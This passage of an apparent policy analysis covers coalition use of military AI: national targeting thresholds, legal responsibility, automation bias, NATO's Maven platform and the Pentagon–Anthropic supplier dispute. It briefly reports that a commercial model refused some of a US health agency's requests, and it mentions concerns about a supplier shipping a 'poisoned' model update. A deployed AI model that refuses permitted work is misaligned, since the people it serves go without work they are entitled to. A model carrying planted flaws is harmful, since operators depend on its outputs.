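In the example, the system would have to wait for a person because the first ally requires one. The log would show whose rule had caused the delay, or whether someone had bypassed it, so the allies could find out before the strike rather than after it.

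National rules cannot always be ranked by strictness. Suppose one ally requires human approval but accepts 80 percent confidence in a target's identification, while another allows autonomous attack but requires 95 percent. Neither rule is stricter overall. A cautious system would require both human approval and 95 percent confidence, which is stricter than either ally's policy. Some rules cannot be combined this way at all, because software can check whether a person has pressed a button but not whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

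#### Does every member get a veto?

The strictest rule gives every participant a veto over actions that use the shared chain. A national caveat normally restricts only the forces of the state that imposes it, but under Oktenli's default it would also restrict the other states' forces.

Suppose each ally's rules would permit a certain kind of attack in 90 percent of cases, and the exceptions were independent of one another. Four allies would all permit it in about 66 percent of cases (0.9^4), and all 32 NATO members in only about 3 percent. The real figures would be higher because allies' rules overlap, but adding members can only make the combined rule stricter.

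The veto is easier to accept if only the states whose equipment, data or people contribute to the attack can use it. If Germany's rules forbade a strike without individual approval, the system could stop using German sensor data for targeting and check whether the remaining allies had enough evidence to proceed. Germany would control only its own contribution, but the others would lose information, perhaps including the image that showed civilians nearby. The system should therefore always keep passing on warnings, even when it withdraws the targeting data.

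Allies could instead vote, but a vote would not help a government whose own law forbids it to take part. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a four-member coalition and compares rules for deciding whether to retaliate against an adversary, including one that usually gives a single member a veto. The model gives no simple answer about which rule is best, and giving every member equal weight did not work best under all assumptions. It concerns political decisions about retaliation, so it is only a loose analogy for a drone strike.

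#### What happens in self-defence?

A strict threshold can be fatal if it allows no exceptions. If a ship detects a missile 20 kilometres away travelling at 300 metres per second, the missile will arrive in about 67 seconds, too soon for the Australian commander's 90-second approval. Air forces and armies already allow crews to defend themselves even under weapons hold.

Any shared threshold needs a similar exception, but allies could interpret the exception so broadly that the threshold no longer restrains them. Oktenli's third ally already considers the disputed attack self-defence, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 fired in self-defence too. Allies would have to agree beforehand on what counts as self-defence. They might allow an automatic response only against an object approaching a particular ship or base, within a set distance, and only with weapons that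 intercept it. A strike on the launcher that fired the object would still need approval. Even then, a mistaken identification could lead the system to destroy a friendly aircraft, so the exception should apply only where the allies have tested identification thoroughly.

#### Who gets to see the thresholds?

In an earlier article, *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026), Oktenli suggests that allies publish national authority profiles stating when their systems may engage, what triggers human review and how people can recall a pending action. Oktenli also warns that an adversary could design provocations that one ally's systems would answer and another's would not. Detailed public profiles would make that easier, so it seems better to publish the general principles and share the exact thresholds only among the participants.

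A state that wanted to keep its rules secret from its allies could have its own computer approve or reject each request. The allies would not see the full rules, but could work out some of them from the pattern of answers. Commanders would also need to know before a mission which requests would probably be rejected. Software that tracks national caveats could help if states kept their entries up to date.

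Oktenli also wants a common, tested procedure for halting any ally's system. This is the most practical part of the plan, and AUKUS is an obvious place to try it because its members have already operated one another's machines. In February 2026, more than 200 people from the three countries tested about 30 autonomous capabilities off Australia's east coast, including a live strike by a one-way attack munition. A common stop command would need strong protection against enemies sending it, and each machine would need a safe response to losing its link. An armed drone might return to base, but an interceptor already flying toward a missile has no equally safe option.

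### Who is responsible in law?

An attack can meet a threshold that both allies accept and still be unlawful. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons, including those they acquire from other states. A party that buys an ally's weapon must therefore do its own review, although it can use the ally's evidence. The two reviews may reach different conclusions if the states have joined different treaties or expect to use the weapon differently.

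AI strains the review process because a weapon can change after approval. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) starts from the familiar point that battlefield technology is outpacing military institutions. The Cove suggests that Australia publish a rule for repeating a review when someone updates, retrains or replaces a model. The rule would also cover decision-support systems, though lawyers disagree about whether such software needs the same kind of review as a weapon.

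The United States is trying to speed up its reviews. A Pentagon memorandum of September 2026 says lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* also describes a requirement to reuse test results and approvals from elsewhere in the government. Ten days may be plenty for a net-firing gun that resembles an approved model. For a system that selects its own targets, an ally should ask whether the lawyers had test results for the places where the system would be used.

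A state that attacks the wrong target because of an ally's data is still responsible for the attack. It must do what is feasible to verify the target, even when the report comes from an ally. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A commander under fire may reasonably rely on a partner's report, but one with an idle drone overhead should check the same report first.

The state that supplied the data may also be responsible. Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility covers a state that helps another to commit a wrongful act. The helper must know the circumstances that make the act wrongful, and the act must be one that would be wrongful if the helper committed it. The International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in 2007. Lawyers still disagree about whether the helper must also intend to assist the wrongful act.

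Suppose state A's software identifies a building as a weapons store, and state B destroys it. If the building was a clinic and neither state knew, B may have failed to verify its target, but A probably did not knowingly assist a wrongful act. The case against A would be much stronger if A had seen several such errors in the same week, knew that B was striking without checking, and kept sending the data. Warning B about the errors is therefore a legal precaution for A. Likewise, if B sends images to A's targeting system, B may be assisting A's strikes.

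The requirement that the act be wrongful for both states matters where their treaties differ. For example, many NATO members have joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, but the United States has not. The convention lets its members take part in operations with states that might use these weapons, but members may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use where they have exclusive control over the choice of munitions. Allies could write a similar rule for AI. Under it, a state that requires human approval of every target could join an operation with a more permissive ally, but its officers could not request an autonomous strike.

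The Cove proposes five questions that a legal adviser should put to a commander before acting on an AI recommendation:

1. Can we distinguish the target as lawful from evidence that does not depend on the AI?
2. Is the expected harm to civilians still proportionate?
3. Where did the recommendation come from, and is there a warning about a partner's data, a recent update or unverified training data?
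4. Do our own rules of engagement authorise the strike, whatever standard the partner's tool follows?
5. If we had ten more seconds, what would we ask?

The fourth question covers the one the Australian commander had to improvise. The first is the most demanding because it requires a separate source, and a second report based on the same photograph would not count. Nobody can investigate all of this in 90 seconds, so the relying state should settle the model's history and the partner's standard before the operation, leaving the adviser free to consider the target. If the answer to the last question could change the decision and waiting is safe, the commander has a good reason to wait.

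### How well do people supervise AI?

All these arrangements rely on people noticing at least some of a machine's errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI system.

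People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a great deal. Task difficulty and self-confidence also mattered. The participants were members of the public, and familiarity with AI has changed since the experiment, so the results don't give error rates for today's officers. But they suggest that giving an ally's operators only a short introduction to a system is risky, because it might remove their suspicion without teaching them when the system is wrong.

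Evidence on whether soldiers defer to AI is mixed. In 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that personnel had approved recommendations from an AI system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military rejected the report's figures and said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that its systems supported human analysis. The Israeli personnel in the more recent experiments tended to reject an AI's targeting advice. However, an experiment cannot reproduce the pressure of a war, and the press report relies on a few people's recollections. Supervisors could plausibly accept AI advice too readily or reject it too readily, and an ally should train them against both errors.

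The US Air Force has tested AI advice with allied operators in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint* (Smith, 2026) describes the third, held in Las Vegas in 2025. Operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked with tools from six industry teams and one Air Force team. In simulated combat, the tools proposed plans for long-range strikes, electronic warfare, space and cyber problems, and moving aircraft between bases. The plans were based on factors such as risk, fuel, timing and routes, and people made the decisions.

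An Air Force official said the tools produced several workable options in seconds, while the usual methods took minutes. Operators reported more confidence in the tools as the experiment went on. One American participant said the software supplied starting points that people could refine.

The trial is good evidence that allied operators can use such tools together, and the organisers helped by keeping it unclassified. Smith's account gives no figures for how often operators accepted a poor plan or rejected a good one, so the rise in confidence could be calibrated trust or the start of automation bias. Faster planning also may not lead to faster decisions. If the software offers ten plans in ten seconds and an officer needs two minutes to examine each, a full review still takes 20 minutes.

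A future trial could hide known errors in some of the plans. If the American operators caught eight errors in ten and the British and Canadian operators caught five, the allies would need better training or more information before they used the tool. The organisers could then shorten the review time until people began to miss more errors, which would give the allies a tested minimum to write into their rules.

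### Is controlling the technology the right aim?

In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that insisting on meaningful human control is "no longer an adequate response". AI will spread well beyond the firing of weapons, into planning, intelligence and command. A commander might still decide when to fire, but software would already have shaped which threats the staff noticed and which options they considered. More oversight of the technology also would not prevent people from misusing it.

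Balis and O'Neill want armed forces to change their institutions instead. Commanders would need to know enough to challenge AI systems as well as work with them. People would have to trust a system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and also the organisation around it, which Balis and O'Neill consider the hardest and perhaps the most important part. They recommend changes to training, careers and the design of headquarters. The paper builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a defence technology company with a commercial interest in the adoption of military AI. Its argument therefore deserves careful examination, but its account of how software shapes decisions early on is convincing.

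War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* acknowledges that Western armed forces cannot use AI targeting at machine speed and keep their present form of oversight. It argues that they should redesign oversight rather than abandon it, and that before fully integrating these systems, allied governments should agree which judgements must remain human. It also argues that the technology that speeds up targeting should improve the checks. For example, NDTV reports that some targeting experts hope software could compare proposed targets with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

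The two positions are compatible within one country, where good institutions give supervisors competence and authority, and technical controls give them information and a way to stop the machine. The case for explicit controls is stronger between countries. A British commander may know how British staff officers train and whether they speak up when they have doubts, but may not know either of these things about the foreign team that configured an ally's software. Joint exercises can slowly build that knowledge. Until then, an agreed list of human decisions, a tested stop procedure and a record of who approved what would give the commander something firmer to rely on.

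## What does NATO's shared Maven system show so far?

Since 2025, staff officers from across NATO have used a shared AI platform, the Maven Smart System NATO. Many governments supply its data, the American company Palantir supplies its core software, and multinational headquarters act on the results. The platform offers the best evidence so far on whether sharing a system lets allies trust one another's AI or only changes whom they have to trust.

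The system is decision-support software. It gathers data that officers used to look up on separate screens, displays them on one map, and lets AI models search, label and summarise them. At SHAPE, the headquarters in Belgium that directs NATO's military operations, the system monitors troop positions on the eastern flank, detects Russian movements, finds gaps in the defences and recommends moving units, according to Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, which draws on reporting by The Times. In a war, it would also help staff choose targets.

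The American original grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (CSIS) describes how a US user can select a target that AI has marked on a video feed, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result, all on one screen. NATO's version shares that core but has its own data, network and users. The American details below come from CSIS, and the NATO details come from *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* (AFCEA, SIGNAL Media) and *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, 2026).

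| | American version | NATO version |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The Pentagon's digital and AI office | Allied Command Operations, on NATO's own servers |
| Users | Roughly 80,000 (an estimate) | More than 10,000 |
| Data | 179 sources at one command in 2024 | 15 connected systems by June 2026 |
| Language models | Anthropic's Claude, before a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 | Models from Mistral and Meta, with more planned |
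| Known use | Helped strike over 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran | Planning, monitoring and exercises |

NATO says its version "supports any AI model" and gives France's Mistral and America's Meta as examples. A headquarters could keep the platform and change the model, for instance if a French model summarised French reports better. But "supports" means only that the software can connect to a model, not that anyone has tested the model on NATO's work. Two headquarters that chose different models could also get conflicting summaries of the same reports, which would bring back the problem Lynch described.

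### From purchase to full capability

NATO's communications agency finalised the Maven contract with Palantir on 25 March 2025, DefenseScoop reported. The purchase took six months from when the requirement was stated, and NATO did not disclose the price, according to Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability*. Palantir faced no competitors, because the allies had agreed to buy from it alone. A SHAPE representative told Janes (2025) that nine NATO nations were already using Maven. NATO planned to demonstrate Maven at its annual interoperability exercise that year, but for technical reasons it did not plan to test the system officially alongside others.

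The rollout then went as follows:

- **May 2025.** Staff first used the system in an exercise, Steadfast Deterrence.
- **Later in 2025.** They used it again in Steadfast Duel. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, had said this would be the command's first real test of the technology, according to NATO's Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025).
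- **March 2026.** The system was running at the joint headquarters in Brunssum in the Netherlands, and the one in Norfolk, Virginia, expected it in April or May, Janes (2026) reported.
- **22 June 2026.** The system reached "full technical operational capability". The communications agency confirmed in a letter to a French general at SHAPE that it met all of the command's requirements.
- **30 June 2026.** SHAPE announced this milestone together with full security accreditation, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

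Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported in November that Maven had reached only "initial" capability, but NATO's own statement that it has reached full technical capability is better evidence. That does not mean everyone uses the system. All 32 members have access, and everyone in Allied Command Operations can use it, but David complained of a "frozen middle" of officers who prefer PowerPoint.

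### One photograph's path to a commander

Having access to the platform does not give a member access to everything on it. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's AI chief, explained to SIGNAL Media how the system applies national restrictions. A photograph of a possible missile launcher might travel like this:

1. A member state's drone takes the photograph, and the state's own analysts or AI model decide that the object may be a launcher.
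2. A national officer decides whether NATO may have the photograph, and marks it "not for targeting".
3. NATO staff responsible for the data turn this condition into a tag in the file's metadata.
4. Maven combines the photograph with information from NATO's intelligence, targeting and operations-centre software. Cryptography keeps the restriction attached to the file as it moves.
5. An intelligence analyst with the right permissions sees the photograph on the map. A targeting officer does not, because the tag keeps it out of the targeting workflow.
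6. The analyst tells the commander about the possible launcher.

This helps the state that owns the photograph, which would otherwise have to trust every recipient not to forward it to the wrong person. Lubecke said that "you can't even make the mistake anymore", which is true of the file but not of what people and software learn from it. The commander now knows where a launcher may be and could send another drone to look. The owner might or might not consider that targeting.

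If a language model uses the photograph to write a summary, the summary may need the tag too. The safest rule would be to copy every restriction onto anything derived from a restricted file, but restrictions would accumulate quickly. If 5 percent of reports carried the tag, a summary of 50 randomly chosen reports would have a 92 percent chance of inheriting it (1 − 0.95^50), so targeting staff could use hardly any such summaries.

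Restrictions also mean that two officers can see different things in the common picture. Suppose allies have photographed 20 launchers, but their governments withhold three of the photographs and mark five others "not for targeting". The intelligence analyst sees 17 launchers and the targeting officer sees 12. An empty patch on the targeting officer's map could mean that nothing is there, nobody has looked, or a restriction is hiding what somebody found. The system could show that a restricted item exists and whom to ask about it, although some owners would object to revealing even that.

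Much of the selection of radar data happens before NATO receives any. ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* explains that over Link 16, the alliance's secure data-sharing standard, a national system sends only objects it has already identified and discards uncertain echoes as clutter. Combining the raw echoes from several radars could reveal targets that no single radar can identify. A separate allied project on the eastern flank has started to connect sensors more directly. In a four-day experiment in Romania, American and allied forces merged data from three manufacturers' radars into one air picture without modifying the equipment, according to UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*.

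### What accreditation does not cover

After the accreditation, David said NATO had "full authorization" to operate Maven "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". But this accreditation, like NATO's approval of the AWS cloud, concerns security. The NATO Security Accreditation Board, which granted it, would have no reason to block a language model that gave the wrong date for a Russian troop movement, as long as only authorised people saw the answer.

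There is little public evidence on whether Maven's outputs are right. NATO's announcement in 2026 describes extensive tests over the previous year but gives no error rates. It says that in Steadfast Deterrence 2026, staff tested automated scripting and the responses of opposing forces, so at least part of the test concerned how well Maven helped run the exercise. That is useful, but simulating a plausible enemy is a different task from finding a real one. NATO's Allied Command Transformation calls the system a practical workbench rather than a "black box". This fairly describes the map and the data tags, but the AI models added to the system are no easier to understand than they would be elsewhere.

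In the best-known American result, a corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. This comparison measures labour and does not show how many of the proposed targets were correct. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) adds that the corps' first experiment, in 2020, did not go especially well, so the users and the software evidently improved with practice.

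Militaries can publish figures on the quality of AI output. In the American, Canadian and British DASH experiment of 2025, which did not test Maven, 97 percent of the plans from the best AI tools were viable and tactically valid. People working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were viable, according to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*. These were initial results, and they compare the best machines with overall human performance, a comparison that favors the machines. Still, with a figure of 97 percent, an ally can ask who judged the plans and what was wrong with the other 3 percent.

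NATO could get similar figures from its own exercises. The organisers write the script, so they know where every simulated unit is. They could count how many units Maven showed correctly, how many it missed, how many it showed where none existed, and how many of these errors the staff caught. The results would depend on how realistic the simulated data were. NATO could share them with all members without revealing how good anyone's sensors are, and it may already have done so in secret.

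Any such test would need repeating because the system keeps growing. In June 2026 it had just under 50 applications, many of them built by military staff rather than by Palantir, and David expected hundreds of people to be building more by the end of the year. NATO's innovation accelerator had also just chosen ten prototypes to add, from 425 proposals. Each application can introduce errors even if the underlying platform is secure. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that policymakers neglect such software because they wrongly assume that it leaves human judgement intact.

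### Four uses in a coalition

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, is more hopeful. In September 2026 it published *Coalition Operations*, a study by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn of how decision-support systems could help allies work together. The study examines four uses, with Maven as the main example. The last column of the table adds an error that would matter in each use.

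| Use | What the software could do | A costly error |
|---|---|---|
| Common operating picture | Put members' data on one map | One wrong label reaches every headquarters |
| Targeting | Bring together target data and national restrictions | The software applies a restriction that has changed |
| Release of information to foreigners | Find the relevant rules and speed up requests | A secret gets out, and nobody can recall it |
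| Translation | Translate messages as they arrive | An order loses the word "not" |

The need is real. CSET describes coalition staff tracking national caveats in "enormous spreadsheets", and language barriers that contributed to near-fatal incidents.

Releasing information is probably the hardest of the four to automate safely. The American version of Maven already has a tool that tracks disclosure policy, processes requests and automatically sends releasable products to partners' networks. Suppose such a tool sorts 1,000 reports, of which 900 may go to an ally and 100 may not, and classifies 98 percent of each group correctly. It releases 884 reports, including two that the ally should not have, and withholds 116, including 18 that the ally could have had. If officers review only the withheld reports, they can release the 18, but the two released by mistake will already have been sent.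 To catch those two, officers would have to read all 884 before release, which would use up most of the time saved. A sensible compromise would be to automate release only for routine kinds of report, where a mistake would do little damage.

CSET concludes that the main obstacles are political and bureaucratic. Governments restrict what they share, their technical and cybersecurity standards differ, and they distrust both their partners and the technology. Some also face a backlash at home over contracts with American companies.

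Yet NATO's Maven received initial security accreditation in six months and full accreditation in a year, while the process can take 18 months on American networks. This is good evidence that NATO can speed up accreditation when its leaders want a system. The researchers' knowledge of Maven is limited, though. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write in the companion study that they used it as their baseline because they had the most direct access to it, and that secrecy restricts what they know about current systems.

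That companion study also supports the conclusion about bureaucracy. It examined how AI could help the American military supply ammunition and plan air sorties, and found that the main obstacle was getting the data, not writing the software. Much of the information was in individual units' PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets. If one country's forces cannot easily get data from one another, some of the trouble between allies must come from ordinary disorganization rather than distrust.

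But some of the rules called "bureaucratic" protect intelligence sources. Distrust of the technology is also partly reasonable as long as nobody outside NATO can see how often it is wrong. The first of CSET's four recommendations is to build and calibrate confidence in these systems. Calibration may mean that officers learn to trust some functions less.

### The data that allies cannot send

Admiral Vandier similarly told reporters in Brussels on 25 November 2026 that NATO already had the technology but could not share classified data on a large scale, according to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*. He also called keeping secret information in a commercial cloud a major problem. NATO's Maven avoids that problem by running in NATO's own data centre, but many other AI systems depend on clouds owned by companies such as Microsoft, Google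 and Oracle.

Sharing data within NATO can be complicated. In The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, Marco Criscuolo, a NATO official responsible for digital strategy, lists five domains of operations, three levels of command and five levels of classification, including unclassified. That makes 75 combinations, without accounting for which of the 32 members owns the data and which others may see them.

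Commercial contracts, as well as secrecy, can limit what NATO's members share. In his May 2026 speech, Lynch said that members share even commercial data through exceptions and workarounds, Military Times reported. He called for new data-use policies, classification guides, contract frameworks and release rules, which he described as "unglamorous work". A company that sells satellite images to one government may not have agreed to let 31 others use them, and a better way to share secrets would not change its contract. The image marked "not for targeting" in Lubecke's example was commercial.

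Sharing more data would also create new risks. Lubecke warned that if a database is protected only by an outer wall, anyone who gets past it can reach everything. A language model makes this worse because it can combine facts quickly. For example, separate reports might show that a ship has loaded fuel, that its crew's leave has ended, and that a harbour pilot is booked for Tuesday. None of these facts is very secret, but together they reveal when the ship will sail. Tags on individual files would not necessarily prevent this, because the user might be allowed to read each file.

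The Atlantic Council therefore recommends shared cloud infrastructure in which members own their data and control who receives it, rather than a central store of everyone's intelligence. It thinks NATO's main problem is speed, integration and trust, rather than a lack of sensors. This approach suits an alliance of sovereign states, but it leaves each member free to withhold even the most important images.

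Vandier's claim that the technology exists is well supported if he means technology for moving, translating and combining data. It is less clear that NATO can tell whether the combined result is right. More data would help a good model but could give a bad one more opportunities to make mistakes.

### Where the trust goes

Critics in several member states object to the company behind the system. NATO bought Maven, but Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports that in April 2026 the head of Germany's military cyber command ruled out buying Maven, calling it unthinkable that a private company's employees could access a national military database. France tested its own system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise in June. General Patrick Justel, the French army's deputy chief of staff, asked whether France should adopt Maven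 "blindly" or look for other solutions.

Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, by contrast, have chosen to use Palantir's products, according to Forsal.pl. The Dutch parliament, however, has called for an alternative within two years. ERR's *NATO tippjuht* reported that Vandier said in May that he knew of no real competitor to Palantir, but that Europeans must own and control the processed data.

David blames much of the criticism on misinformation. He says that NATO owns its data, hosts the system itself and controls every update. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, told Reuters that customers decide whether Palantir staff take part, and that any who did would need the right nationality and security clearance. If these claims are true, they largely answer the German commander's objection, but a government may still worry about relying on an American supplier.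 Controlling updates also lets NATO refuse a new version, but NATO still needs some other way to judge whether that version is better.

Maven partly solves the trust problem for states that contribute data. Software enforces many of their restrictions, so these states no longer have to rely on every foreign officer to respect them. They rely instead on the people who write the access rules, and on Palantir's software to apply those rules correctly.

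Much less has changed for a commander who receives the results. The identification of the launcher on the map is still only as reliable as the analysts or model that made it. If a single nation supplied those analysts or that model, the commander still needs to know their definitions, thresholds and error rates, and a common map can make it easier to forget to ask. Maven could help by attaching this information to every item, much as it already attaches restrictions. Lubecke's tags show that the software can carry such details, so it would be harder to persuade each government to supply them.

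Members could test the access rules fairly easily. A state could submit 300 harmless dummy images marked "not for targeting" and have its own officers look for them in the targeting workflow. If none appeared, the state could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of such files reach that workflow (3 / 300). Checking whether Maven's models are right would take more work, because someone would have to find out where the launchers really were.

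## What if the supplier or its government changes or withdraws the system?

Even if NATO tested a model on its shared Maven platform and found that it located launchers accurately, NATO still wouldn't know whether it could use that model next year. A supplier can end access, issue a new version that behaves differently, or change the permitted uses, and its government can push it to do any of these. Good performance can even make the loss worse, because staff come to depend on the model and forget how to manage without it.

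Militaries have already faced such changes. In March 2025 the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week and suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government service for commercial satellite images. That September, Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Suppliers can also loosen their terms. Meta's licence for its Llama models barred military use until November 2024, when the company made exceptions for the United States and its Five Eyes partners.

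### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented case is American, and the facts come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

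In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive defended them in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Amodei (2026) argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, which can assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

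Hegseth objected that no vendor should have a veto over the military. In January 2026 he had ordered an "any lawful use" clause for all the Pentagon's AI contracts, within 180 days according to Rosen (2026) in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. A Pentagon negotiator also said that Anthropic wanted officials to call it in real time for exceptions to its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. Thayer (2026) replies in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

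On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government acted on 27 February and 3 March.

| Measure | What it covered | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's order | All use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies, with up to six months to phase it out | Unlawful retaliation for the company's speech |
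| Hegseth's announcement | Any business between Anthropic and companies that work with the military | Unlawful; Hegseth had no authority to order such a boycott |
| Designation under a defence procurement law, Section 3252 | Anthropic's products in national-security systems | Unlawful |
| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law | Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |

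Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. The government first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. But deployed copies of Claude do not change by themselves, and the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access them. The government then argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

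The case over the 2018 law went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which ordered both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

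On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

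Even if Anthropic wins in court, Claude might not return to the Pentagon. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reports that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September. Judge Lin's ruling also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Lawsuits are therefore a poor way for users to keep a system running, even though they can protect a company from unlawful punishment.

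### What the dispute means for allies

The surviving designation can affect allied companies, though it does not order any allied government to stop using Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises firms inside and outside the United States to check their American government contracts, because some may have to report their use of Anthropic's products and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to. A British firm that makes parts under a Pentagon contract might therefore have to remove Claude from that work, but the designation would not cover its separate work for the British Ministry of Defence.

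Allies may fear that such a firm would remove Claude everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions of its product. There is some evidence of this kind of caution. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts. But the California court's order describes damage to Anthropic, American agencies and contractors, and does not establish that any NATO or Five Eyes government lost access.

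The dispute could affect even an ally that has never used Claude. The American version of Maven relied on Claude before the dispute, so the reports allies receive from American systems may now come from a different model. If so, what allies had learned about when to doubt those reports might no longer apply.

The supplier's own limits on use also protect allies less than they might seem to. Ball (2026) points out in *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals* that Anthropic objected only to *domestic* mass surveillance, so its objection did not cover surveillance of Europeans. The ban on autonomous warfare applied regardless of nationality, but it was a contract term that the company had no technical means to enforce, and Washington threatened to override it. An ally whose parliament had accepted an American system because of such a term would have had reason to worry.

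Some limits come from a model's training instead. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. There was no sign of malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An allied army that bought a commercial model could face similar refusals when asking about explosives or nerve agents, and might wait longer for a fix.

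The appeals court's reasoning also gives allies an argument. If the Pentagon may reasonably worry about how an American company trains its models, a European government may reasonably worry about the same company and about Washington putting pressure on it.

### What F-35 partners could and could not get

The F-35, an American fighter aircraft that many allies fly, has raised similar questions for two decades. Britain contributed about $2 billion to its development, more than any other foreign partner. In 2006 a British minister, Lord Drayson, warned American senators that Britain might not buy the aircraft without the technology to operate it independently. The two governments then agreed that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain its F-35s. But in 2009 a programme official told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code, the text of the programs that run the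 aircraft. American engineers would change the software and send new versions to everyone.

Partners gained more influence over mission data, the files that help an F-35 recognise radars and other threats. Australia and Britain share a laboratory that prepares these files, and Norway and Italy share another. This lets them tailor the data, but both laboratories are at an American air base in Florida, so the partners still depend on American facilities. Israel negotiated permission to add its own electronic-warfare equipment.

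The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, which Washington feared would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey had helped pay for the aircraft and made parts for it, but never received its own.

The pause in American support for Ukraine in March 2025 revived rumours that the F-35 had a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable it remotely. The F-35 programme office denied this, and Belgium's defence chief said the aircraft was not remote-controlled. No public evidence shows that such a switch exists, although partners without the source code cannot easily rule it out. Washington would have little need for one, because it could withhold spare parts, software updates and support for mission data. The aircraft could keep flying for a while, but over time fewer would be fit to fly, and those that did fly would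 recognise fewer new threats.

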